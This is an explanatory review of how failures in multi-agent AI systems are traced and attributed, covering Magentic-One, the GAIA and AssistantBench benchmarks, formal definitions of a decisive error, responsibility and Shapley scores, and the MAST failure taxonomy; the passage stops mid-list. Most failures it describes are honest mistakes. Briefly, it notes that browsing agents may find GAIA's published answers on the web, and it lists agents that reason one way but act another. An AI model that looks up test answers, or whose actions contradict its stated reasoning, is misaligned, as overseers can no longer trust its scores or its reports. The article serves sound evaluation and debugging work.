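# Debugging multi-agent AI systems: from measuring failures to fixing them

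## How multi-agent AI systems work and how their failures are investigated

A multi-agent AI system is a team of AI agents that work together on one task. Each agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with a role, instructions and tools, such as a web browser. An agent works in steps. At each step, the model reads what has happened so far, chooses an action and receives the result. The agents send each other messages or share files and data. Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work and instructs the others.

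Teams of AI agents often fail without crashing. A conventional program that breaks will often stop or print an error message, but a team of agents can finish its run and return a wrong answer. The evidence is in the trace, the ordered record of what each agent did during the run, which can be more than a hundred steps long. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes how an invented fact or a misrouted message can pass from agent to agent until the later errors hide the original one. Debugging a team means finding where a run went wrong and then changing the system so that it goes wrong less often, which a developer may not manage even after finding the error.

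### Magentic-One

Microsoft Research released Magentic-One, a typical system of this kind, in 2024 (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). Its Orchestrator agent directs four others: a WebSurfer, which operates a web browser; a FileSurfer, which opens and reads documents; a Coder, which writes Python programs; and a ComputerTerminal, which runs them. The ComputerTerminal is called an agent even though it contains no language model. This layout is common, and *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) describes two other systems, OpenDeepResearch and OWL, as similar to it.

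When a task arrives, the Orchestrator starts a document called the task ledger, which lists facts the user has given, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. The Orchestrator then writes a step-by-step plan in plain language and assigns each step to a team member, though no agent has to follow the plan exactly.

The Orchestrator then works in a loop. Before each step, it answers five questions: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether the team is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. If the team is stuck or repeating itself, a counter goes up. Once the counter passes two, the Orchestrator leaves the loop, considers what may have gone wrong, and revises the ledger and the plan. The agents then clear their working memory and start on the new plan. The run ends when the Orchestrator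 judges the task complete or the team hits a limit on time or attempts.

Two features of this design matter for debugging. First, the Orchestrator decides when the work is done, so the run ends if it wrongly judges the task complete. Second, it acts only through other agents, and details can easily be lost between them. Fourney and colleagues compare the WebSurfer arrangement to telephone technical support, where one party knows what to do and the other can see the screen.

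Along with its answer, the system returns a trace, whose contents depend on the logging software. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of such records and found tools that capture calls to the model, calls to tools with their inputs and results, messages between agents, and metadata such as timings and cost. Some tools also keep the plans or reasons that an agent stated. Wang, Sun and colleagues warn that more detail does not always settle what happened. A trace may show that the WebSurfer failed to get information from a page without showing whether the page contained it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had to send their human readers back to the websites to find out.

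### GAIA and AssistantBench

Many studies of failure draw their tasks from two question sets. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but tedious to answer. Each has one short correct answer (a number, a few words or a list), so a program can mark it by matching text. The easiest level needs at most one tool and about five steps, and the middle level needs several tools and roughly five to ten steps. The hardest level has no limit on either. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, taking 6 to 17 minutes on each, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly. The answers to 300 questions are kept secret, and the rest are public.

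*MA-Mesh* (2026) uses a GAIA question as its example. The question comes with a file that lists the monthly revenue, rent and "type" of each vendor in a shopping mall. The task is to give the type of the vendor that makes the least money relative to its rent.

*AssistantBench* is narrower and uses only the open web. Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) asked people for searches they had recently needed to do that took at least several minutes, such as finding a suitable fitness class nearby. Crowdworkers wrote variations on these, and 35 specialists added tasks from their own professions, bringing the total to 214. Answers can earn partial credit, such as when a number is close to the correct one. No system in the original tests scored above about 26 points out of 100.

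Both sets suit research on debugging because the tasks are long enough to go wrong in many places, yet the outcome is easy to check. But the check covers only the final answer, so it can make a run look better or worse than it was. Even a right answer sometimes requires a look at the trace, because GAIA's published answers are on the web, where a browsing agent may come across them. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) therefore searched all 803 of its stored GAIA runs for visits to pages known to carry GAIA material.

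### A run that finishes normally and is wrong

The trace below is invented, but it follows Magentic-One's division of labour on the mall question. Suppose the file lists a bookshop that takes in $6,000 a month and pays $1,000 in rent, and a restaurant that takes in $9,000 and pays $4,500. Every other vendor takes in more than $9,000 and at least three times its rent. The restaurant takes in only twice its rent, the lowest ratio in the mall, so the correct answer is "restaurant".

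| Step | Agent | What the trace records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Plans to read the file, find the vendor and report its type |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Instructs the FileSurfer to open the spreadsheet |
| 3 | FileSurfer | Returns the full table, with no values missing |
| 4 | Orchestrator | Instructs the Coder to find the vendor that makes the least money |
| 5 | Coder | Writes a program that sorts the vendors by revenue and prints the lowest |
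| 6 | ComputerTerminal | Runs the program without errors; the output is the bookshop's row |
| 7 | Orchestrator | Marks the request as satisfied and answers "bookshop" |

Nothing in this run looks like a malfunction. The file opened, the code ran, and the team stopped normally after seven steps. But the instruction in step 4 left out "relative to the rent". The Coder followed that instruction, though it might have caught the omission if it could see the original question. In step 7, the Orchestrator could have compared the answer with the question but did not. Because a correction at any of these points could have saved the run, it is hard to say which agent caused the failure.

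The missing check in step 7 is a familiar fault. When Fourney and colleagues sorted the problems in Magentic-One's logs, the second most common label was "insufficient-verification-steps", for tasks that agents marked complete without properly checking the data. The most common was for agents that kept repeating an action that wasn't working. GPT-4o, the model that ran most of the team, also wrote the post-mortems and devised the labels, so the ranking is better treated as a list of problems to investigate than as a measurement of how common they are.

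### From evaluation to improvement

Developers usually run a multi-agent system on a set of tasks, evaluate the answers, attribute the failures to particular agents or steps, change something, and repeat. Zhang and colleagues describe attribution as the neglected step, which researchers mostly leave to people willing to read the logs. They want to connect evaluation and attribution, and quote the evaluation theorist Michael Scriven: "evaluation is not an end in itself, but a means to improvement."

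In the mall example, the run produces an answer and a trace. Evaluation marks the answer as a fail, and the marks for many tasks are combined into a success rate. Attribution names a suspected agent and step, ideally with a reason. Here, the hypothesis is that the Orchestrator dropped a condition at step 4. Developers then change the system and retest it, which produces a second set of marks. They have to compare the two sets task by task, because a change can fix some tasks and break others that used to work. Developers call these newly broken tasks regressions, and an average can hide them.

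A success rate alone is a poor guide to what to change. Magentic-One's stronger version answered 38% of GAIA's test questions correctly. That figure is useful for comparing it with rival systems, but it doesn't show why the other 62% failed. The WebSurfer may have missed a link, the Coder may have misread a column, or the Orchestrator may have stopped too early, and each of these problems needs a different fix. More detailed scores help only a little. Zhang and colleagues discuss DevAI, a coding benchmark that marks many separate requirements for each task. These marks give developers more reference points, but they still have to work out which component fell short.

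Removing agents from a team does not show how often each one makes mistakes. When Fourney and colleagues removed agents from Magentic-One, performance dropped by between 21% and 39%, with the largest drop when they removed the FileSurfer. The team needs its FileSurfer, but that agent may still make many mistakes.

Retesting can also mislead. Agents on GAIA use live search results and models whose output varies, so the same system can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, as *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out. If an unchanged system has a 30% chance of correctly answering each of 20 questions it previously failed, rerunning them should produce about six correct answers. A developer who had edited a prompt before the rerun might well attribute those six to the edit.

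Developers can also tune a system too closely to the tasks they use for debugging. Fourney and colleagues split WebArena, a set of tasks on mock websites, into one part for debugging and another that they ran only once. Magentic-One completed 35.1% of the debugging tasks and 30.5% of the others, which they took as a sign of mild over-fitting. With about 400 tasks in each part, the gap could also be due to chance, but holding some tasks back is still the right precaution.

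### Rescue, repair and redesign

"Fixing" a failure can mean three quite different things, and research papers do not always keep them apart.

A rescue makes one failed run succeed without changing the system. In the mall example, someone could go back to step 4, put the missing words into the instruction and let the run continue to "restaurant". The same Orchestrator may still drop a condition from another question later. Re-planning when stuck, as Magentic-One does, has the same limitation. It may save the current run, but the system discards whatever it learned when the task ends. On WebArena, Fourney and colleagues saw the agents work out the same sub-tasks "over and over".

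A repair is a lasting change to one component, such as a prompt or a tool, that should prevent the failure in future runs. For example, Magentic-One's agents kept objecting that they were on the wrong website, because the WebArena tasks refer to a forum as Reddit although the site is a look-alike running other software. The developers fixed this by adding a few sentences of explanation to the prompt. For the mall question, the equivalent would be a standing instruction to the Orchestrator to pass on every condition in the user's request. To check whether that works, a developer needs to test the system on new tasks, including tasks it already gets right, since longer instructions might confuse a Coder that was working well.

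A redesign changes the team's structure, such as its roles, the order of work, its checks or the number of agents. For example, a redesign might add an agent that compares every answer with the original question. Fourney and colleagues instead simplified Magentic-One by replacing its Orchestrator with one that only chose who should act next, with no ledgers or plan, and performance fell by 31%. Redesigns need the broadest test because they affect every run, and an extra checker adds expense and delay even on tasks that don't need it. Magentic-One already took up to tens of minutes, and perhaps several dollars, per task.

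The categories can blur. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that act for different people and share something, such as the money for a group food order. Blocking the agents from placing an order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning them without the block. This rule is a redesign because it changes the sequence of steps in every run, but the result is a count of rescued orders. The comparison with plain reruns accounts for failed orders that would have succeeded by chance on another try. It does not show how the rule affects orders that were already going well.

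Attribution research commonly defines the decisive error as the mistake whose correction would have made a failed run succeed. It therefore leans towards rescuing individual runs, and improving the system takes further work. Qi and colleagues found that existing systems largely lack a way to turn a diagnosis into a change in how the team of agents is organised.

### Larger teams and older traces

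Agent teams have outgrown the five-member model. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers spent 28.7 hours reproducing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI put 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). People also design less of the structure. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, writes that models have learned to organise agents themselves, though he had expected this to take the kind of care that goes into building a company. But Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, and struggle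 when they have to deal with each other as peers.

Many of the datasets for testing attribution methods contain traces from older systems. Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' collection of labelled failures, has traces from teams of at most five agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the longest trace has 130 steps. Magentic-One scored 38% on GAIA's hidden questions. On the public questions, the best score in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%, and *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) reports 76.4% for one of its agents. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but current systems probably no longer make many of the mistakes in the older traces. A method that spots those mistakes well may be worse at spotting the ones that remain.

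## What it means for an agent to have caused a failure

Several different corrections could have made the mall run succeed, so which agent caused the failure depends on what "caused" means. Much of the research on failure attribution follows Zhang and colleagues, who formally define a decisive error as one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

### The definition of a decisive error

Suppose a user asks what it will cost two adults and a child to visit a castle in 2026. Adult tickets cost $12 and child tickets cost $6, so the answer is $30. Three agents take one step each:

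1. The planner tells the searcher to find the 2026 prices, and tells the writer to work out the total for two adults and a child.
2. The searcher opens an old page and reports the 2025 prices, $10 and $5, without a date.
3. The writer adds these up correctly and answers $25.

The table gives the parts of the definition in slightly simplified notation.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the castle run |
|---|---|---|
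| τ | The trace: a starting state, an action, the next state, and so on to the end | The instruction, the reported prices and the answer |
| Z(τ) | The outcome: 1 for failure, 0 for success | 1, because $25 is wrong |
| (i, t) | A mistake by agent i at step t | (searcher, 2) |
| I(i, t) | The intervention: keep the steps before t, replace the mistake with a correct action, and let later steps change | The searcher reports $12 and $6 instead |
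| τ′ | The trace after the intervention | The writer now answers $30 |
| Δ(i, t) | 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise 0 | 1 |
| C(τ) | Every mistake for which Δ = 1 | Only (searcher, 2) |
| (i\*, t\*) | The earliest mistake in C(τ) | (searcher, 2) |

Exactly one agent acts at each step, so identifying the step also identifies the agent. In this example, it makes sense to blame the searcher. The wrong total first appears in the writer's answer, but the writer correctly added the prices it had. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the visible error at the end the "final failure symptom", which may be a consequence of something much earlier. A developer would start with the searcher, perhaps by telling it to check the date of every page it uses.

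### Three hard cases

**Either fix would suffice.** Suppose the planner left out the year, and the searcher would have found the right page if it had known the year. The searcher could also have checked which prices were current. Correcting either agent alone now produces $30, so Δ is 1 for both. *DoVer* (2025), which describes a method of testing suspected causes by editing agents' messages, notes that many failures have more than one workable repair.

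Zhang and colleagues break the tie by choosing the earliest mistake, which is the planner's. This gives each failed run a single label, which makes attribution methods easier to score. But the earliest mistake isn't necessarily the easiest to fix or the most likely to happen again. If vague instructions are common, a searcher that checks dates might prevent more failures than one better instruction would.

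The labels in Who&When may not follow this rule. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then one of that agent's steps. An annotator who thought the old page was a more serious mistake than the vague instruction would have picked the searcher, whereas the formula gives the planner.

**Both fixes are needed.** Suppose the planner names the year, the searcher still reports the 2025 prices, and the writer forgets the child and answers $20. Correcting only the searcher changes the answer to $24, and correcting only the writer changes it to $25. Both answers are wrong, so Δ is 0 for each mistake and C(τ) is empty, which means the run has no decisive error despite containing two obvious mistakes.

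The legal idea of a "but-for" cause avoids this problem. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) formalises it so that a cause can be a set of actions, if changing all of them would have prevented the failure and changing only some would not. The searcher's and the writer's mistakes are then a cause together. Finding such sets can require many tests, since a 100-step trace contains 4,950 pairs of steps.

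*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) keeps to one step instead. If no single correction makes the run succeed, it chooses the one that reduces the failure most. This works only if some wrong answers count as better than others. If we judge answers by their distance from $30, correcting the writer helps slightly more than correcting the searcher, but different ticket prices could reverse that.

**A later agent could have caught the error.** Suppose the searcher's message had been headed "2025 prices", and the writer could have sent the searcher back for current ones but didn't. The searcher still made the earliest mistake, but a developer might prefer to change the writer, because a date check there would catch old prices from any source.

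Whether the writer made a mistake depends on its job. If nobody told it to check dates, its only fault was failing to do something extra. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a definition of cause that considers what is normal, because people also consider this when they judge causes. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) points out that dismissing everything after the first error would also be wrong, because it would penalise agents that try to repair earlier mistakes.

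### What counts as the correct action

Calculating Δ requires deciding what the correct action was, and Zhang and colleagues leave that open. If any replacement is allowed, the writer could write "$30", so the last step of almost any failed run would be decisive. The planner could also put the answer in its first instruction, so the first step of almost every failed run would count as the decisive error under the earliest-error rule.

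To prevent this, a correction should use only information that the agent had, or could have obtained, at that step. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark in which one model tries to repair another's failed run, imposes a related limit. The repairing model may replace one action, and the software deletes any free-text reason or summary attached to it, so the model can't use the replacement to send the agent a plan.

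The steps after the correction also need a rule. Zhang and colleagues write that these are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the searcher would also make the writer remember the child, so the searcher's mistake would be decisive after all. The mistake is not decisive if the same writer carries on as before, unaided, which is the approach Canale and Soulis use.

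Researchers also differ on who supplies the correction. In *AgenTracer* (2025), an analyzer agent proposes it. In *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes an ideal action and predicts whether it would have made the run succeed, without executing it. The human annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also judge from the trace alone.

There may be no single ideal action to find. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that the verdict depends on how the observer thinks the team should have approached the task. In one of its examples, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another is happy for them to start by writing code. In the castle run, two people can read the trace correctly and still disagree. Someone who thinks a planner should always name the official website will find a mistake at step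 1, while someone who would accept any current page will not.

### Allowing for randomness

Even with an agreed correction, the result can vary from run to run. Suppose a developer restarts the castle run at step 2 many times. With the searcher's original message, the team succeeds in 20% of reruns, perhaps because the writer sometimes looks up the prices itself. With the corrected message, it succeeds in 60%, because the writer sometimes makes a different mistake. A single corrected rerun could therefore give Δ = 1 or Δ = 0. The difference between the two success rates is more informative:

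P(success with the corrected action) − P(success with the original action) = 60% − 20% = 40 percentage points

Without the subtraction, the correction's measured effect would include the 20% of reruns that succeed anyway. Canale and Soulis call this difference "causal repair" and estimate it from five continuations with the correction and five without. Five is very few for a developer studying one failed run. Three successes with the correction and one without would give a difference of 40 points. But if the correction had no effect and both true success rates were 40%, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in six.

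The 40 points are also an average over reruns, so it remains uncertain whether the correction would have saved the original run. Suppose that out of 100 reruns, 80 fail with the original message and 40 fail with the correction. If the correction never spoils a run that would have succeeded, it rescues 40 of the 80 failures. If it spoils all 20 successes, the 60 successes with the correction must all come from those 80 failures. The chance that it would have saved the original run is therefore between 50% and 75%. More reruns can't narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same random draw both with and without the correction. Triantafyllou and colleagues make the general point that when agents behave randomly, working out what would have happened in a particular run requires further assumptions.

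The baseline can differ too. Canale and Soulis repeat the agent's original action, which keeps the mistake in place. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lets the model choose again at that step. Every later step then changes, so a harmless early step can appear to matter because restarting there gives a later agent another chance. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still has a statistically detectable effect. If the planner left out the year, this rule could pick the searcher, while the earliest-error rule picks the planner.

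### Degree of responsibility

Researchers studied shared causes well before there were teams of language models. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no verdict on whether an action caused an outcome with a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that action. For example, if a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each person who voted for the winner has responsibility 1.

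In the original castle run, the searcher has responsibility 1. When the planner also leaves out the year, both agents have responsibility 1, because either fix would be enough. When the writer forgets the child, the searcher and the writer have responsibility 1/2 each. These scores are useful to a developer because 1 means that fixing that agent alone would have been enough for the run, and 1/2 means that one other fix is needed as well. They don't help a developer choose between two agents that both score 1.

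Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame depends on what the agent knew. They define it as the agent's expected responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting. If the searcher had reason to think that one page in ten was out of date, its degree of blame for the wrong answer is only 0.1, even though its responsibility is 1. When blame is that much lower than responsibility, the developer might do better to give the searcher a more reliable source than to rewrite its prompt.

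### The Shapley value

In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues distinguish failure attribution, which looks for the source of a failure, from credit allocation, which measures how much each agent contributed regardless of the outcome. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard tool for credit allocation, and *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies it to failure attribution.

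The method is to imagine correcting the agents one at a time, in every possible order. Whenever a correction turns failure into success, the agent just corrected gets the credit. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders. In symbols, let v(S) be 1 if correcting all the agents in group S saves the run, and 0 otherwise. With n agents, agent i's share is:

βᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

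The sum covers every group S that leaves out agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in the group.

When the planner leaves out the year, whichever of the planner and the searcher comes first in the order gets the credit, so each scores 1/2. When the writer forgets the child, whichever of the searcher and the writer comes second gets the credit, so each again scores 1/2. The shares always add up to the whole failure, but a developer who saw only these numbers would not know whether to make one change or two.

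Shah tested the method on a simulated run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method estimated their shares at 0.44 and 0.45 and gave almost nothing to a third, irrelevant step. The shares added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91, whereas testing each step alone overstated the combined effect. The number of groups doubles with each extra agent or step, so for long traces Shah estimates the shares from a random sample of orders.

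### Blame in multi-agent decision making

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several ways of dividing blame among agents when a team does worse than it could have. It studies average performance, but its methods also apply to single runs if correcting an agent's mistake replaces having the agent adopt a better way of acting.

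The simplest method, marginal contribution, assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement it could have made alone. This is close to Δ without the earliest-error rule, and it fails in the same cases. In one simulation, four agents moved through a network and earned rewards when enough of them made the right choice. The method assigned no blame to anyone when at least two agents had to change their choices, and the total blame exceeded the loss when any one agent could have fixed the outcome alone.

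Triantafyllou and colleagues propose an alternative called average participation. It takes every group of agents that could be corrected together, splits the resulting improvement equally among the members whose corrections can ever make a difference, and averages over all the groups. Three agents form seven groups. When the writer forgets the child, correcting only two of those groups can save the run: the searcher with the writer, and all three agents. The searcher and the writer therefore get 1/7 each.

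| What went wrong | Earliest decisive error | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old page | Searcher | Searcher 1 | Searcher 1 | Searcher 4/7 |
| Missing year and old page | Planner | Planner 1, searcher 1 | 1/2 each | 3/7 each |
| Old page and forgotten child | None | Searcher 1/2, writer 1/2 | 1/2 each | 1/7 each |
| Old page, with a date the writer should have noticed | Searcher | Searcher 1, writer 1 | 1/2 each | 3/7 each |

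A developer who sees a low total for average participation can expect few corrections to work unless they are made together. The drawback is that this measure leaves some of the failure unassigned.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that no method of assigning blame can have all four of these desirable properties: the blame adds up to the whole loss, agents that contribute equally get equal blame, agents that make no difference get none, and an agent's blame does not rise when it changes its behaviour in a way that helps the team. The Shapley value has the first three, so it lacks the fourth. A developer who tunes an agent's prompt to reduce its Shapley score could therefore make the team perform worse, and would be safer measuring the team's success directly.

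Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) study agents that react to one another. In one example, an assassin poisons a glass at the first opportunity, but would have done it at the second if the glass had still been clean. Saving the victim requires changing both decisions, even though the assassin didn't actually poison the glass at the second opportunity. The researchers therefore count an action as a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the changed scenario as it actually had when it acted. They treat any other change required to save the victim as a background condition.

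This works well for the assassin but less well for the writer that forgot the child. If the searcher had reported the right prices, the writer would have had different information, so the searcher's report is a cause with responsibility 1/2 and the writer gets no responsibility. A developer should still fix the writer, because it would probably have forgotten the child whatever the tickets cost.

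### When an agent is the wrong unit

All these methods divide responsibility for a failure among agents, but the defect may be in the team's data or settings. Suppose the team keeps ticket prices in a shared file that nobody has updated since 2025, and the searcher reads it correctly. If "check the official website" counts as the correct action, the formula assigns responsibility to the searcher, although the better fix is to update the file or give its contents an expiry date. If the team's settings also block the searcher from the website, it had no way to find the right prices, and the developer needs to change a permission.

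*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. In one example, a system reassigns a job from one agent to another without telling the first, which carries on and tries to save its out-of-date work. The first agent behaved correctly given the information it had. To block the save, the shared destination must check each agent's authority against the current assignment.

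Labels can hide such defects. Zhang and colleagues, for example, told their annotators to choose an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. Interventions can test more than agents' actions. Shah's software can also replace the result of a tool call, so a developer could swap the 2025 price file for a current one and see whether the answer changes. A missing check is harder to test this way because the trace contains no step to replace, so the developer has to redesign the team to add one.

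## Studies in which people read failed runs

Much of what researchers know about failures in multi-agent systems comes from people reading traces. Some readers sort the mistakes in many runs into types to find which recur. Others name the agent and step responsible for each failure, and researchers then use those labels to score automatic attribution methods. Neither group changes the system, so neither can observe whether correcting a mistake would have made the run succeed.

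### How researchers built the MAST list

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a widely used list of failure types. The October 2025 version has 14 types.

Six experts read 150 traces from five systems that wrote programs or solved mathematics problems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They used grounded theory, a method that starts without any categories. Readers note what they see, compare their notes, and group them into types until further reading reveals no new types.

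Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the types in the same way. Each labelled the same five traces independently. They discussed every disagreement, rewrote, merged or dropped definitions, and moved on to another five. They did this three times, and their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement due to chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

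A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failure types are absent from most traces. If two people each ticked a type at random in 10% of traces, they would agree on 82% of traces, mostly because neither ticked it, but their kappa would be 0.

The kappa of 0.88 comes from rounds of five traces, not from all 150, and the annotators had spent about ten hours settling their disagreements. A later round is a better test of how well the definitions carry over to other systems. It applied them unchanged to OpenManus and Magentic-One, neither of which had been used to write the definitions, and kappa was 0.79.

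Labelling by hand was too slow for a large dataset, so Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1. They gave it the definitions and a few human-labelled examples, and it labelled 1,642 traces at an average of about $1.80 each. On a held-out set from the agreement rounds, it matched the human labels 94% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, so the kappa was 0.77. The model missed 23% of the labels that people had applied, and 17% of the labels it gave had no human match.

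A model other than o1 might have labelled the traces differently. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, compared several models as judges and found that they could disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even with identical inputs and definitions. But those judges had only the team's final response and the correct answer, whereas o1 had the whole trace.

### The 14 types

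Cemri and colleagues put the failure types into three groups: system design (44.2% of the failures), misalignment between agents (32.3%), and verification (23.5%).

| Group | Type | What a reader finds in the trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task | The team breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying a role | An agent does another agent's job | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | The team redoes finished work | 15.7% |
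| | Losing history | An agent goes back to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | The team carries on after it should have finished | 12.4% |
| Misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue starts again for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Not asking | An agent guesses when an instruction is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Derailment | The team drifts to a different task | 7.4% |
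| | Withholding information | An agent doesn't pass on something others need | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| | Missing or partial check | Nobody properly checks the result | 8.2% |
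| | Incorrect check | An agent checks the result and gets the check wrong | 9.1% |

**System design.** Two agents in a system called AG2 received a mathematics problem about making gift bows from ribbon. The problem omitted the amount of ribbon and the size of the bows, and one agent correctly replied that nobody could solve it. The other sent back a stock message telling it to continue, and the two kept repeating this exchange. The label is "not knowing when to stop". It makes sense to call this a design failure because the original prompt gave the agents no way to report that a problem had no answer.

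**Misalignment.** In one run, the task was to calculate how many more hours a painter needs to finish 12 rooms at seven hours each, with five already painted. The correct answer is 49. One agent answered 14 because it subtracted the five finished rooms twice. It then reviewed another agent's correct solution and rated its confidence in the review at 10 out of 10. It wrote that the other agent had made an arithmetic error, gave 49 as the corrected result, and still submitted 14 as its final answer. Cemri and colleagues label this as ignoring another agent's input and as an incorrect check.

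**Verification.** In one problem, a student remembers eight of nine quiz scores and knows that the mean of all nine is 70. One agent miscounted the quizzes as ten and concluded that the missing score was 130, when the correct answer is 60. Neither agent checked the answer by recalculating the mean, which would have come to about 78 and exposed the mistake.

The boundaries between types are less clear than these examples suggest. In one run, an agent that operated a phone app did not tell its supervisor the required username format, the supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues labelled this "withholding information", but "not asking" describes the same exchange from the supervisor's side. They acknowledge that similar behaviour can have different root causes, and that their labelling model may confuse types with similar symptoms.

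The group names also suggest causes that the labels don't establish. A reasoning–action mismatch can occur inside a single agent, and without that type the misalignment group would shrink from 32.3% to about 19%. Cemri and colleagues write that agents may disobey the task because the team is badly designed, the user's request is vague, or the model is poor at following instructions, but the totals count all three as system design. The 44.2% share for system design is therefore weak evidence for their view that better organisation matters more than better models.

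### What the frequencies can tell a developer

The percentages add up to 100, so they must be shares of all the labels, not of the runs. Repeated steps account for 15.7% of labels, but they can be far more common in a particular system. When ChatDev, a simulated software company, ran on a Qwen model, 96 of its 100 runs contained repeated steps.

The totals also depend on which systems the researchers ran most. Of the 1,642 traces, 1,357 came from ChatDev, AG2 and MetaGPT, another simulated software company. Two hundred traces came from teams running on CodeLlama-7b, a small and weak model. These runs averaged about seven labels each, compared with two and a half for the Qwen runs, so each one adds more to the totals.

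Developers would do better to label their own system's traces than to rely on the overall ranking, because systems fail in different ways. OpenManus tended to repeat steps, whereas the team of agents that Cemri and colleagues built for AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, often stopped too early. With the same model and tasks, MetaGPT had at least 60% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

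Some systems also fail in ways that MAST does not cover. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep private records and do not share a workspace. Three MAST types (repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets) do not arise there because they depend on a shared process. Other failures have no MAST equivalent. For example, a team may never discover that one of its members has the capability it needs.

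A bigger limitation is that a common mistake may do no harm. *MAD*, the public dataset of labelled traces, records whether each type of mistake occurred in each run. In the mall example, the labels might be "disobeying the task" and "missing or partial check", but they wouldn't show which mistake mattered more or whether fixing either would have produced "restaurant".

Comparing failed runs with successful ones helps show which problems are linked to failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST types to both kinds of run from its own agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so some repetition may be a normal part of exploring a problem. Incorrect checks appeared in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones. A developer who can work on only one of these should probably start with the checks, although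 repetition is slightly more common in failed runs.

Even that is only a correlation. Harder tasks could cause both more bad checks and more failures, in which case improving the checks might not help much.

Cemri and colleagues made a similar comparison for ChatDev and MetaGPT but found that checks were often flawed even in successful runs. They singled out "not knowing when to stop" as one of the more "fatal" types of failure because it appeared only in failed runs. But their percentages fit a sample of just 22 successful runs and 38 failed ones, with four instances of this type. Four runs picked at random from those 60 would all be failed ones about 15% of the time.

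To show that a type of mistake causes failures, researchers have to change the system and measure the effect. Cemri and colleagues later used their list to guide changes to ChatDev that raised its success rate, but that evidence comes from the experiment, not from the labels.

### How three experts labelled Who&When

MAST labels describe a whole run, while each Who&When label names one agent, one step and a reason. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems. These systems are less varied than 127 independently designed ones would be, because an algorithm generated 126 of them, building a new team of agents for each question. Each of the 126 contributed one trace of 5 to 10 steps. The remaining 58 traces came from Magentic-One and were often much longer.

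Three experts in AI agents did the labelling, in three rounds:

1. They divided the traces equally, so one person labelled each trace. They also marked every label they had any doubt about.
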